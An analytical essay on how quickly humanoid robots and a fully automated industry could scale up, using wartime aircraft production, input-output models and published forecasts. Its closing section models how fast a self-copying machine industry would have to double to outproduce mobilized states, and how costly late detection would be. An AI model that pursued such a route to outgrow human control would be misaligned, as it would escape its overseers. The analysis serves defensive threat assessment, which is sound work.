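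- 1.5 to 3 million seems clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively and the factories open on time.
- More than 15 million would need unusual luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

The design of a robot's hands affects how many reducers it needs, because each finger joint needs its own drive. Optimus has about 50 actuators, the units that move its joints, in each hand. If most companies copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

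Tesla is already trying such a conversion. *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reports that the company makes its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, in space where it used to assemble electric cars, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. Lambert put output at several hundred a week in September 2026. To reach Musk's target, Tesla would have to double output every two and a half to three months. American heavy bomber output took about four months to double in its best year. Musk's target, about a million robots a year, would also require twice as many planetary reducers as the world now makes, if Optimus uses as many as Denain and Rivière's typical robot.

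Suppliers were already falling behind in September, and Musk has warned of a slow start with setbacks. Tesla's October update set no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). The first customers may get their robots in 2027, according to Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026).

### A billion robots a year

Todd gets a far higher number by comparing weights. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If car factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion, as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and thinks reaching it might take less than five years. Without the car factories, he says, output would have to double every year for 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots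 a year to a billion.

But a kilogram of robot probably takes much more work to make than a kilogram of car. *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024) quotes the writer Brian Potter, who says that before the war an aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound to build as a car. If the same were true of robots, all the world's car factories could make only 42 to 56 million a year.

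That is too pessimistic, because workers built those aircraft largely by hand. By 1944 the labour cost per pound of airframe had fallen by about two-thirds. If the whole cost of robots fell by a similar amount, the total would rise to between 125 and 170 million a year, still well short of a billion.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, replied to Todd with a guess based on wartime aircraft production. After a quick look at the data, he thought combat aircraft output had risen tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled every year. He inferred that robot output might grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years, if people ran the expansion as they had in the war.

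The figures in *The Production Record* show slower growth. Combat aircraft output rose by factors of 3.1, 2.7, 2.2 and 1.4 in the four years from 1941 to 1944, and took a little over two years to grow tenfold. Heavy bombers came closest to tenfold growth in a single year. In 1942 their output rose 8.2-fold by number and 9.6-fold by weight, from a base of 313 aircraft. (A separate table of aircraft by type seems to show other bursts of growth, but its figures for 1940 cover only July to December.)

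Kokotajlo slightly overstates the speed of the early surge, but his larger error is extending that pace to five years. By his own account of the war, output would rise tenfold once, over one or two years, and then double every year. That would take production from 10,000 robots a year to between 800,000 and 1.6 million after five years. Even growing 3.1 times a year, the highest multiplier for combat aircraft, would bring it only to about 3 million. Todd also noticed that wartime industry had never kept up tenfold growth for five years.

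Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives a slower estimate of 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots. The wartime record fits the fast end of that range. If humanoid output grew 2.8-fold every year, the rate Denain and Rivière give for fighter aircraft, it would take nearly 11 years to rise from 16,000 to a billion.

### Suppliers and repairs

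One of Todd's readers objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. A large car plant depends on a region of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own, and it stops when one of them fails to deliver. The reader also thought robots were more like surgical robots or chip-making equipment than cars, and expected the scale-up to take 20 years.

Denain and Rivière's data on parts support the point about suppliers. Making a billion humanoids a year would require 2,000 times the present output of planetary reducers and 220 times that of servo motors. The robots could also use the world's entire battery output, about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That would give each robot 2 kilowatt-hours, enough for less than seven hours of work at the 0.3 kilowatts Todd assumes.

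Repairs would take more parts. Todd assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years and needs maintenance worth a third of its price each year. That maintenance figure may be too low. In discussion, Todd guessed that maintaining a car costs less than 10 per cent of its price each year, but another reader replied that ordinary cars are a poor guide. An average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years, while one that ran for 20 hours a day would cover about a million and wear out several engines and transmissions. The reader put the cost of maintaining such a car at more like 220 per cent of its price.

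The US Army Air Corps had a similar problem. It had spent its money on complete aircraft and neglected spare parts, so by the summer of 1941 it had to use about a fifth of its newly delivered aircraft for parts. Robot makers who wanted impressive production figures could make the same mistake.

### Wartime conversion in AI 2027

Kokotajlo expected a superintelligence to reach a billion robots a year in about one year instead of five. He argued that it would need much less practical experience than a human company, because it could study the records of existing manufacturers and plan the conversion of their factories in perhaps a week. He thought the conversion itself might take six months and yield a million robots a year. He also noted that the rocket company SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, although both face the same physical limits.

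An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how countries at war converted car factories to make planes and tanks and rerouted materials and transport. It then imagines superintelligent systems directing a similar conversion to robot production about five times as fast, which it calls a reasonable guess but very uncertain. In the story, the United States and China set up special zones where AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which is more than Denain and Rivière's plausible range for two years later. The scenario adds that the young robot economy grows faster because it can buy from the human economy and take over its equipment, so its early growth is largely conversion.

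In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander describes the speed-up as doing in one year what wartime officials did in three, a factor of three rather than five. His example, Willow Run, had management problems. Ford delivered its first bombers from there in September 1942, but a year later production was so far behind that army officials suggested a government takeover. The plant did not reach its peak of 428 bombers a month until August 1944.

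Better management could reduce delays like these. *The Production Record* cites a study that named the time companies needed to build up their management as one of the main limits on wartime expansion. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. In March 1943 the head of the Aircraft Production Board blamed management for most production delays, while the Army Air Forces blamed material shortages.

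If the first explanation was right, capable AI managers could have saved a great deal of time. They would have helped less with missing equipment. A bomber plant in Omaha, for example, was supposed to have all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half of them.

A fivefold speed-up would cut the time to convert an engine factory and make its special machinery from 23 months to less than five. American car makers can already retool an assembly plant in six to ten months, so five months is conceivable for the final assembly of robots. It is much less certain for makers of gears and sensors, who would first need new machines from toolmakers with long order backlogs.

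## How fast an automated industry could double itself

The American stock of machine tools took 6.6 years to double during the war. For a fully automated industry, estimates run from several years down to a few days, and nearly all of them depend on a simple relation:

growth rate of capital = s × (Y / K) − d

This is the formula for the self-building factory, except that productive capital K and yearly output Y are measured in dollars. The reinvestment share is s, and the yearly wear is d. New capital now starts producing at once instead of at the end of the year, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate.

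American manufacturing produces about 48 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, according to official figures that Forethought uses. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts typical yearly wear at 10 to 20 per cent for equipment and 2 to 4 per cent for buildings, so 8 per cent is a fair guess for a mixture of the two. If the owners reinvest all their output, capital grows by 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40 a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. If they reinvest a quarter of it, capital grows by 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 a year and doubles in about 17 years. Replacing worn-out capital takes a sixth of output, so a fourfold cut in reinvestment cuts growth tenfold, and reinvesting only a sixth stops growth.

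Tanks count as output but don't add to capital. Suppose an economy with the same figures spends a sixth of its output on replacing worn-out plant and 2 per cent on arms. If it raises the arms share to 40 per cent by cutting civilian goods, arms output grows twentyfold and capital doesn't grow at all. Longer shifts and better organization raise Y / K, which could also speed up the growth of capital, but wartime governments put most of the gain into weapons. Output per machine in American metalworking nearly tripled between 1939 and 1944. The Soviet Union in 1942 was the extreme case, with s at zero.

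### Steelworks and machine shops

Y / K is a ratio for all capital combined, but a steelworks cannot do the work of a machine shop. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow when its many industries depend on one another.

Suppose an economy consists only of steelworks and machine shops. Each machine in a steelworks makes a ton of steel a year, and each machine in a shop turns a ton of steel into one new machine a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If there are 50 machines in each industry, the steelworks make 50 tons, the shops make 50 machines, and 10 machines wear out, so the stock of machines grows by 40 per cent a year.

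Now suppose the steelworks have only 10 machines and the shops have 90. There is enough steel for only 10 new machines, so 80 of the shop machines stand idle, and the new machines only replace the ones that wear out. If no one can move a machine once it is in place, the best plan is to send every new one to the steelworks until they have as many machines as the shops.

| | Even start (50 and 50) | Too little steel (10 and 90) |
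|---|---|---|
| Growth of all machines at first | 40% a year | none |
| Growth of steelworks at first | 40% a year | 90% a year |
| First doubling of all machines | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Second doubling | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Von Neumann's growth rate, here 40 per cent, is the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, and only one mix of industries achieves it. An economy with the wrong mix first has to correct that mix, and while it does, its scarcest industry may grow very fast even though the economy as a whole hardly grows.

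Input-output tables, with companion tables of each industry's equipment, supply the same information for a real economy. The condition for balanced growth is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry, A gives the goods that production uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, B the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and g the growth rate. Everything the economy makes therefore goes back into making things. A computer finds the growth rate and the mix that satisfy the equation.

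In 1945 Leontief used input-output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

### Binder's estimate for the American economy

In August 2026 Binder applied this method to 402 American industries. Binder assumed the production methods of 2017, but with robots and computer chips replacing all labour. Output then doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction lags included.

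The technical version in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 industries. In it, a $30,000 robot body works around the clock and does the work of about four people, while $425,000 worth of data centre does the thinking for about 130. Robots and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Construction makes up 19.5 per cent, up from 4.7 per cent today, and machinery 17.1 per cent, up from 1.1 per cent.

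The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as Binder adds each cost. The right-hand column still allows for maintenance and other ordinary stoppages.

| What the calculation includes | Present operating hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| + cost of robots and chips | 15 months | 11 months |
| + dearer minerals and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
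| + construction lags | 18 months | 14 months |
| + consumption of part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

At present operating hours, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25, according to the technical tables. These figures don't support the claim in Binder's article that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

The article also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This is twice the figure of about 10 months in the first two rows of the right-hand column, so it seems to leave out construction lags and more expensive minerals. The article also seems to mean half of the output left after the economy replaces its worn-out capital. In the simple equation, reinvesting half of all output gives a growth rate of 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, or a doubling time of 4.3 years, which is two and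 a half times the figure for full reinvestment rather than twice.

Binder expects most owners to reinvest more than half, because those who saved less would fall behind. A reader of the series asked who would buy all the output if the economy doubled so often, and another replied that countries could have arms races, which have no natural limit. An arms race would use the output, but weapons don't add to capital, so it could slow growth by lowering the reinvestment share, as the war did.

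### The slower first doubling

Like the economy with too little steel, today's economy makes little of what a growing industry needs, though it has plenty of shops, offices and hospitals. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how that mix would change, using 71 industries. The model assumes that robots and AI can do all work from the first day and that people's consumption never falls below today's level.

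Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, much as output of narrow categories of products did in the war. Energy takes far longer because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats energy output as the best single proxy for the size of the economy. With everything running around the clock, energy output in the model doubles in 2.4 years if new plant is ready immediately. With a half-year construction lag and a reinvestment share of 50 per cent, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Raising the reinvestment share above about 70 per cent has almost no effect, because the industries that make capital goods cannot absorb the extra money.

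In the model, converting existing capital saves a few months at most, even though a planner can demolish any of the American economy's roughly $50 trillion in fixed assets and reuse the parts. Much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use in building factories, and most other capital is already used to make things people need. Conversion was easier for the wartime government because the car industry could switch to making the weapons it wanted. To multiply its own capital, an economy needs more power stations and steelworks, and it has no idle industry to convert into them.

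### Forethought's two shortcuts

Forethought reaches a similar answer with much simpler arithmetic in a note it labels rough research. One method divides the value of factories by the value they produce each year. In 2022, American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and produced $2.6 trillion of value, which gives about two years. (The note gives the figures in billions, but the official figures are in trillions, and the ratio is the same.)

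Two years is the payback time, the time the original factories would take to produce their own value. If new factories start producing as soon as they are ready, capital doubles sooner, in 1.4 years. Wear of 8 per cent a year lengthens the doubling time to the 1.7 years calculated above.

Forethought then adjusts its estimate for factors that would slow or speed up doubling. Complex factories can take more than a year to build, and about half the cost of making capital is human labour, which robots would have to replace. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Forethought's final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

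To copy itself, an industry must also build the mines and power stations its factories depend on. Binder's tables include these and still give faster growth than the simple ratio, probably because the fastest-growing mix relies heavily on construction, which needs relatively little capital for its output.

The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Binder gets six weeks, mostly by assuming a robot that costs $30,000.

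Forethought lengthens its estimate for two reasons. A robot's price today covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the maker can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. An industry that doubled every year would have to recover it in about one year, which would make this part of the robot's cost ten times higher. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it back to about one.

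Forethought rightly puts less weight on this method. A robot earns $240,000 only while workers are scarce. If robots became plentiful, wages would fall and the payback time would lengthen, even if factories made robots as quickly as before. The payback time therefore indicates how eagerly investors would buy the first robots, but it is a poor measure of how fast an industry could copy itself. The note also states its conclusion inconsistently, as "on the order of a year" in one place and "a few years" in another.

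### Falling costs and faster growth

The calculation so far assumes that technology stays the same, which gives a constant doubling time. Forethought expects doubling to speed up because products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. If factories and robots cost half as much, the same effort yields twice as much new capital, and the growth rate doubles. Forethought estimates from the cost records of several industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times for each halving of cost. For the economy as a whole, it estimates three doublings per halving.

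Suppose capital takes a year to double at first and its cost halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued forever, the periods would add up to six years and the industry would be infinitely large by then, so the rule has to fail sooner.

Costs could stop falling early, even as more units are made. Liberty ships stopped getting much cheaper after the first two hundred at each large yard. Some of Forethought's figures, including the one for the whole economy, relate costs to research spending rather than the number of units made. As the note acknowledges, a single type of equipment that improved slowly could also hold back everything else.

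Forethought uses animals to estimate the fastest growth that technology might ever allow. A female fruit fly can lay up to 100 eggs a day, which become adults in about a week. In ideal conditions, two flies could become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over one day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double in about six weeks. Forethought takes doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot growth. In its summary of the interview with Shulman, 80,000 Hours uses the same kind of comparison to suggest that a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long a machine economy would take to copy itself.

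Calling this an upper bound is odd, because an animal shows only that a certain speed is possible, and machines might be faster. But industry probably couldn't come close, because flies grow on food that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to smelt metal or build power lines.

Forethought also extends its cost trends to 100 trillion robots, the number that a twentieth of the Earth's sunlight could power. Depending on the rate of learning, the doubling time falls to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. These results vary so widely that the method gives little reason to believe any of them.

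### A lunar factory and a small machine shop

Engineers have also tried to design a self-copying industry from its parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes an automated Moon factory that a NASA team planned in the summer of 1980. It would start with a 100-ton "seed". Robots would dig up lunar soil, and the factory would extract the chemical elements it needed, make parts from them and assemble the parts to expand itself.

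According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the seed would need 1.7 megawatts of power and include a seven-ton plant for making chips. After ten years of copying, the factory would be a thousand times larger, which is one doubling a year. But the team assumed the one-year replication time, partly because earlier studies had given similar figures. The one-year figure therefore doesn't independently support Binder's and Forethought's estimates, even though it agrees with them.

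The study is more useful on closure, the extent to which a factory can supply its own needs. American industry uses 84 chemical elements. To extract enough of each, the lunar factory would have to process about 3,000 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of new factory, and would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. The team redesigned the factory to use only 18 elements, which cut the soil needed to 45 kilograms. Supplying just 90 per cent of its materials would take 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, depending on the design. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent, which they call "vitamins". The equivalent on Earth would be an industry that made its own steel and motors but bought its chips.

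A much faster estimate depends on such imports. In a comment on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an engineer puts the doubling time of a miniature automated machine shop at about five weeks. The calculation starts from a machinist who would need about a year to build all the machines in an ordinary shop. Shrinking everything to a fifth of normal size makes the work five times faster, because the tools have less distance to travel. Working around the clock makes it another four times faster, but a robot's clumsiness doubles the time. Together, these factors reduce the year to a tenth of a year.

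Some of the scaling is uncertain because motors and ovens don't shrink as well as lathes, and a very small steel furnace loses too much heat. The larger difficulty is that the shop gets its steel, electronics and power from outside, so each new shop would need another set of electronics.

Binder's tables suggest that five weeks is not absurd for the shop alone. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each industry would take to produce enough of its own product to replace the capital behind it, including its suppliers' capital. This would take 29 days for machine tool makers and nearly 19 months for electric power from today's solar panels. Machine shops could copy themselves every few weeks only while they were a small part of a much larger economy, as the wartime rubber plants were.

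### Whether machines could do every task

All these estimates assume that machines can do every job in the chain. Binder argues that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot, and that today's robot hardware is good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work.

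Earlier attempts at full automation are less encouraging. In 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million factory where robots, with about 100 staff, made other robots. Freitas and Merkle report that it failed economically and closed, and that a new version opened in 1998. Its robots assembled finished parts, so they were far from copying a whole industry. In 2004 people still did most of the cable and sensor fitting. The computer scientist Raj Reddy predicted in 1995 that machines able to make 95 per cent of themselves would be within reach in twenty years, which was much too early.

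Those factories used machines that could barely see and could not adapt, so their failure doesn't rule out success with far better AI, but it suggests that the last few tasks could take a long time to automate. Binder thinks industry could grow twentyfold while people still do one task in twenty. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take between four and nine years if each doubling takes one to two years. If people still had to do a fifth of the tasks, growth would reach its limit after 2.3 doublings.

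A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because input-output tables can show what would follow from full automation but not when it will arrive or whether governments will allow it.

### Whether dollars can stand for machines

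Binder wants to measure physical output, but the tables record dollars. Dollars can stand in for physical output as long as a dollar's worth of machinery consists of roughly the same machines before and after the expansion. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now, and the mix of machines would surely change.

The data are also coarser than they appear, because the calculation uses 398 industries but the figures for total capital cover only about 70 groups of industries. Averaging doesn't seem to exaggerate growth, however. For the United States with free labour, the calculated growth rate is 0.61 a year with 398 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.54 with 45. A version for 18 rich countries gives broadly similar results.

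Averages can still hide a bottleneck. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the most advanced computer chips might be the main obstacle, because they are extremely complex to make and new plants take years to build. Binder replied that chip-making is a small fraction of the capital the economy needs, so builders could offset long delays by expanding it more, but accepted that the question needed more study.

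Thread grinders were few but essential to wartime production, and with government priority their numbers doubled every 20 months. That was fast, but it would still have held back an economy that could otherwise double every year. Advanced chip-making equipment is probably harder to multiply than grinders were, though an industry could avoid some of the problem by using simpler chips.

### Construction lags, wear and scarce materials

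A factory under construction ties up steel and machines that produce nothing. If each unit of capital makes a units of new capital a year and the new capital starts work after a lag of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With *a* = 0.8 and no lag, capital doubles in about 10 months. A half-year lag lengthens this to 14 months. If better technology doubles *a* to 1.6, the doubling time is 5 months without the lag and 8.5 with it. Doubling *a* again to 3.2 brings these to 2.6 and 5.5 months. As the doubling time gets shorter, it depends more on how quickly builders can finish the work and less on the cost of machines. Forethought's rule that halving costs doubles the growth rate is therefore less accurate when there is a lag.

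The effective lag is about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before the factory opens. During the war, new American aircraft plants took an average of 31 months to reach full operation, which implies an effective lag of 15 or 16 months. In Binder's model, capital still doubles in about 18 months with a two-year lag for buildings and a half-year lag for equipment. Slow construction is therefore consistent with the estimate of one to two years, but it would rule out doubling in a few months. In rich countries, planning rules cause much of the delay. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that cities in China and Dubai have gone up very quickly, and that governments allow more building when it pays more.

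Harder use would also wear machines out sooner. Official statistics mostly estimate wear from a machine's age. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if wear rose in proportion to use, growth with machines running around the clock would be about 2.5 percentage points lower, a small change to a rate of 79 per cent a year.

Metals are also a modest problem. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today, and an economy ten times the size would have to mine ore of around 0.15 per cent. Binder estimates that a ton of copper would then need about three times as much mining capital. But mining is such a small part of the economy that worse ores of all metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

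Energy is a more serious limit. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. If the economy ran on solar or nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030, its doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 17 or 18, not counting construction delays. The solar case includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader called this far too little, and Binder agreed it was not enough, so the doubling time with solar is probably longer.

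### Which estimates need new inventions

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also considers how industry could grow faster with methods that factories use now or have used before. An automated industry would not need offices. It could build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a 30-year lifespan adds little value in an economy that doubles every year. It could also return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, with robots as the workers. Together, these changes give a doubling time of four to eight months. The estimate that Binder considers best grounded is a little over seven months. It drops the offices and uses old methods only for goods that statisticians can compare in physical units.

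The fourth part of the series considers solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25. A power system made of these panels, together with the factories that make them, could double in ten days to a month. The system relies on solar cells that no one yet produces on a large scale, and robots and chips might take much longer to copy than panels.

| Doubling time | What doubles | What it needs |
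|---|---|---|
| 4–5 years | American energy output, for the first time | AI and robots that can do all the work |
| 1–2 years | A mature automated economy | The same |
| 4–8 months | The same economy with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and some older methods | The same, and a combination of methods that no one has tried |
| About 5 weeks | Miniature machine shops | A machine that no one has built, with electronics from outside |
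| 10 days to a month | Solar power and the factories behind it | New solar cells and decades of engineering |
| Days to weeks | Robots that multiply like flies or rats | Technology for which there is no design |

Only the first two rows are based on production methods that factories use today, and even these assume robots far more capable than those of 2026. Given such robots, one to two years is the best-supported doubling time for an industry that already has the right mix of plants. The first doubling would probably take about four years. Doubling in four to eight months is possible without new science, but it requires very fast construction and probably heavy use of fossil fuels. In Binder's model, replacing fossil fuels with today's solar panels lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 17, even without the offices.

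## The arithmetic of defenders against a growing machine industry

A self-replicating industry that doubled every one or two years would start out tiny compared with the states it might threaten, which would own nearly all the world's factories. Those states could switch factories to making arms, as the United States did. A simple model, made for this report, illustrates how long that would keep them ahead. Its round numbers are assumptions, not forecasts.

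The defenders have 100 units of productive capital, and each unit makes one unit of output a year. They raise their arms share from 2 to 40 per cent in four years, as the United States did from 1939 to 1943, and hold it there. Their arms output therefore rises from 2 units a year to 40. The machine industry starts with a seed of A units, which are just as productive. It reinvests everything and makes no weapons, so after t years its capital is A × 2^(t/T), where T is its doubling time. Once it has 40 units, it can turn all of them to arms and match the fully mobilized defenders, who neither copy nor attack it in the model. Setting A × 2^(t/T) equal to 40 gives the time it needs to draw level:

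t = T × log₂(40 / A)

The logarithm is the number of times the industry has to double. A seed of 1 unit has to double 5.3 times, which takes 5.3 years if T is one year.

If the defenders' 100 units represent the $5.4 trillion of physical capital in American manufacturing, a seed of 1 unit is worth $54 billion.

### How fast the machine industry would have to grow

The table shows the longest doubling time with which the machine industry could draw level by the defenders' fourth year.

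| Seed size | In dollars | Doublings needed | Longest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | $540 billion | 2.0 | 24 months |
| 1 unit | $54 billion | 5.3 | 9 months |
| 0.1 units | $5.4 billion | 8.6 | under 6 months |
| 0.01 units | $540 million | 12.0 | 4 months |

The best-supported doubling time for an automated industry with the right mix of plants is one to two years. At that speed, only a large seed would be in time. It would have to be 2.5 units if the industry doubled every year, or 10 units if it doubled every two years. A seed of 1 unit would have to double every nine months, much faster than the 14 months Binder calculates for present production methods with construction lags, so seeds this small would need methods that no one has tried.

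A seed's relative size also depends on who is defending. American factories make about 17 per cent of the world's manufactured goods. If factories elsewhere need as much capital for the same output, $54 billion is a seed of about 0.17 units against the whole world, and the machine industry has to double 2.6 more times than it would against the United States alone.

The row for 10 units makes the defenders look safer than they are. They make only 2 units of arms a year at the start, so a seed of 10 units that turned to arms at once would produce five times as much. If the machine industry doubled every two years, the defenders would match its capacity only as they completed their surge. Until then they would depend on the weapons they already had.

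### The surge and the doublings year by year

If the machine industry starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, the defenders stay ahead for more than five years.

| Year | Defenders' arms output | Machine industry's capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 |
| 5 | 40 | 32 |
| 6 | 40 | 64 |
| 8 | 40 | 256 |

During the surge, the defenders' arms output doubles every 11 months, slightly faster than the machine industry's capital. The defenders achieve this by raising the arms share, while their capital does not grow at all. After the fourth year they cannot raise that share much further, and two years later the machine industry can outproduce them by 60 per cent. Comparing only growth rates in the fourth year would therefore wrongly suggest that the defenders were pulling away.

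In the model's early years, a surge can beat a rival that grows just as fast, because the defenders start with much more capital. But if the rival's capital keeps doubling faster than the defenders' own, the rival eventually wins despite a one-time rise in the arms share. A larger surge or a smaller seed only delays the rival's win.

If the defenders' capital also grows, doubling every D years, the time becomes

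t = log₂(40 / A) / (1/T − 1/D)

If the defenders' doubling time D is 6.6 years, the wartime figure for American machine tools, the machine industry catches up after 6.3 years instead of 5.3. If the machine industry doubles every three years, it takes 29 years to catch up, and if it doubles no faster than the defenders, it never does. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this last case with the United States, whose economy stays eight times the size of Britain's if both grow at the same exponential rate.

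*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models two rival economic blocs over 20 years, and its results divide in a similar way. The model follows the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, use of AI and hardware. In some runs the gaps close because the follower copies technology or the leader's investment is delayed. In others each gap widens the next. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs, and lengthening the leader's head start from 3 months to 24 hardly changed that share. Where capital adjusted quickly, however, the longer head start raised the share of runs that ended with the leader at least 100 times as rich as the follower from 46 to 62 per cent.

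Sytsma drew the inputs evenly from wide ranges, several of which have no evidence behind them, so these shares are not probabilities. Many of the runs that count as divergent also ended with the leader only about 30 per cent richer. The result that applies here is that the feedbacks determine whether the gap widens or narrows, while the head start mostly determines its size.

### Changing one assumption at a time

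Each row below changes one thing in the case with a seed of 1 unit and a doubling time of one year.

| Change | Years until the machine industry draws level |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| Defenders' capital doubles every 6.6 years | 6.3 |
| Defenders raise their arms share to 60 per cent | 5.9 |
| Machine industry doubles every two years | 10.6 |
| Machine industry reinvests half and arms with half | 10.5 |
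| Its doubling time halves after every three doublings | 4.2 |
| Outside investors add 1 unit of capital a year | 4.1 |
| It can never grow beyond 50 units | 7.6 |
| It must match all the weapons the defenders have made since the start | 8.8 |

The defenders gain little from a higher arms share. Multiplying their arms output by a factor f delays the machine industry by T × log₂ f years, where T is the machine industry's doubling time in years, so doubling their arms output by any means delays it by one doubling time. Raising the arms share from 40 per cent to 60, close to what the Soviet Union reached in 1942, would cause great hardship and, if T is one year, delay the machine industry by seven months.

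The American economy also grew 1.78-fold from 1939 to 1943, partly because it had idle workers and plants. The same growth in the model would give the defenders another 10 months, but countries near full employment might not be able to grow that fast.

The machine industry loses much more time if it builds weapons along the way. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. If only half its capital makes arms, the industry needs 80 units instead of 40 to match the defenders, which takes 6.3 doublings, or 10.5 years. It may take longer. If full reinvestment doubles capital in exactly one year, reinvesting half the output left after replacing worn-out machines doubles it in two years, and the industry needs 12.6 years.

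The delay might be worthwhile for an industry at risk of attack, but the industry would gain little protection. After four years, it would be making fewer than 3 units of arms a year, compared with the defenders' 40.

If costs halved after every three doublings, as Forethought estimates for the economy as a whole, and the doubling time fell with them, the machine industry would draw level after 4.2 years instead of 5.3. Smaller seeds would gain more because they need more doublings to draw level. A seed of 0.1 units would take 5.2 years instead of 8.6.

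### The cost of noticing late

If the defenders begin to mobilize L years after the machine industry starts to grow, the industry will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/T). The table assumes a seed of 1 unit and shows the machine industry's size when the defenders complete their four-year surge to 40 units.

| Delay | Machine industry after the surge, T = 1 year | Machine industry after the surge, T = 2 years |
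|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| 1 year | 32 | 6 |
| 2 years | 64 | 8 |
| 3 years | 128 | 11 |

If the machine industry doubles every year, a one-year delay leaves the defenders only about four months between completing their surge and losing their lead. After a two-year delay, the industry has 4 units to the defenders' 2 when they start, and they never catch up. If the industry doubles every two years, the defenders could delay for three years and still outproduce it more than threefold at the end of their surge.

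Sytsma's simulations also show the harm in waiting, though the follower in them restricts the leader's technology and hardware instead of making arms. In runs with self-improving AI, strong restrictions prevented a 100-fold income gap about a quarter of the time if they began early, but only 12 per cent of the time if they began when the leader was already five times as rich. In runs without self-improving AI, where the leader's advantage came mainly from reinvestment, the same late restrictions worked 93 per cent of the time. A machine industry that grew by copying present-day factories would be closer to the runs without self-improving AI.

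A 100-fold gap would be hard to reverse. By Sytsma's arithmetic, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would invest as much in one year as the follower could produce in ten years.

### How much warning the United States had

The four-year American surge began in 1939, more than two years before the United States entered the war. According to the figures Losman and colleagues quote, slightly more than half of the rise from 2 to 40 per cent, measured in doublings, had happened by 1941, nearly all of it in peacetime. The four-year surge in the model is therefore based on a country that started early.

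The United States had signs of danger even before 1939. In January 1938, Roosevelt told Congress that years of efforts to limit armaments had failed (*Message to Congress Recommending Increased Defense Appropriations*, 1938). That November he called for an Air Corps of 10,000 planes, though military planners had suggested at most 7,000. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, he mainly wanted an aircraft industry large enough to supply Britain and France.

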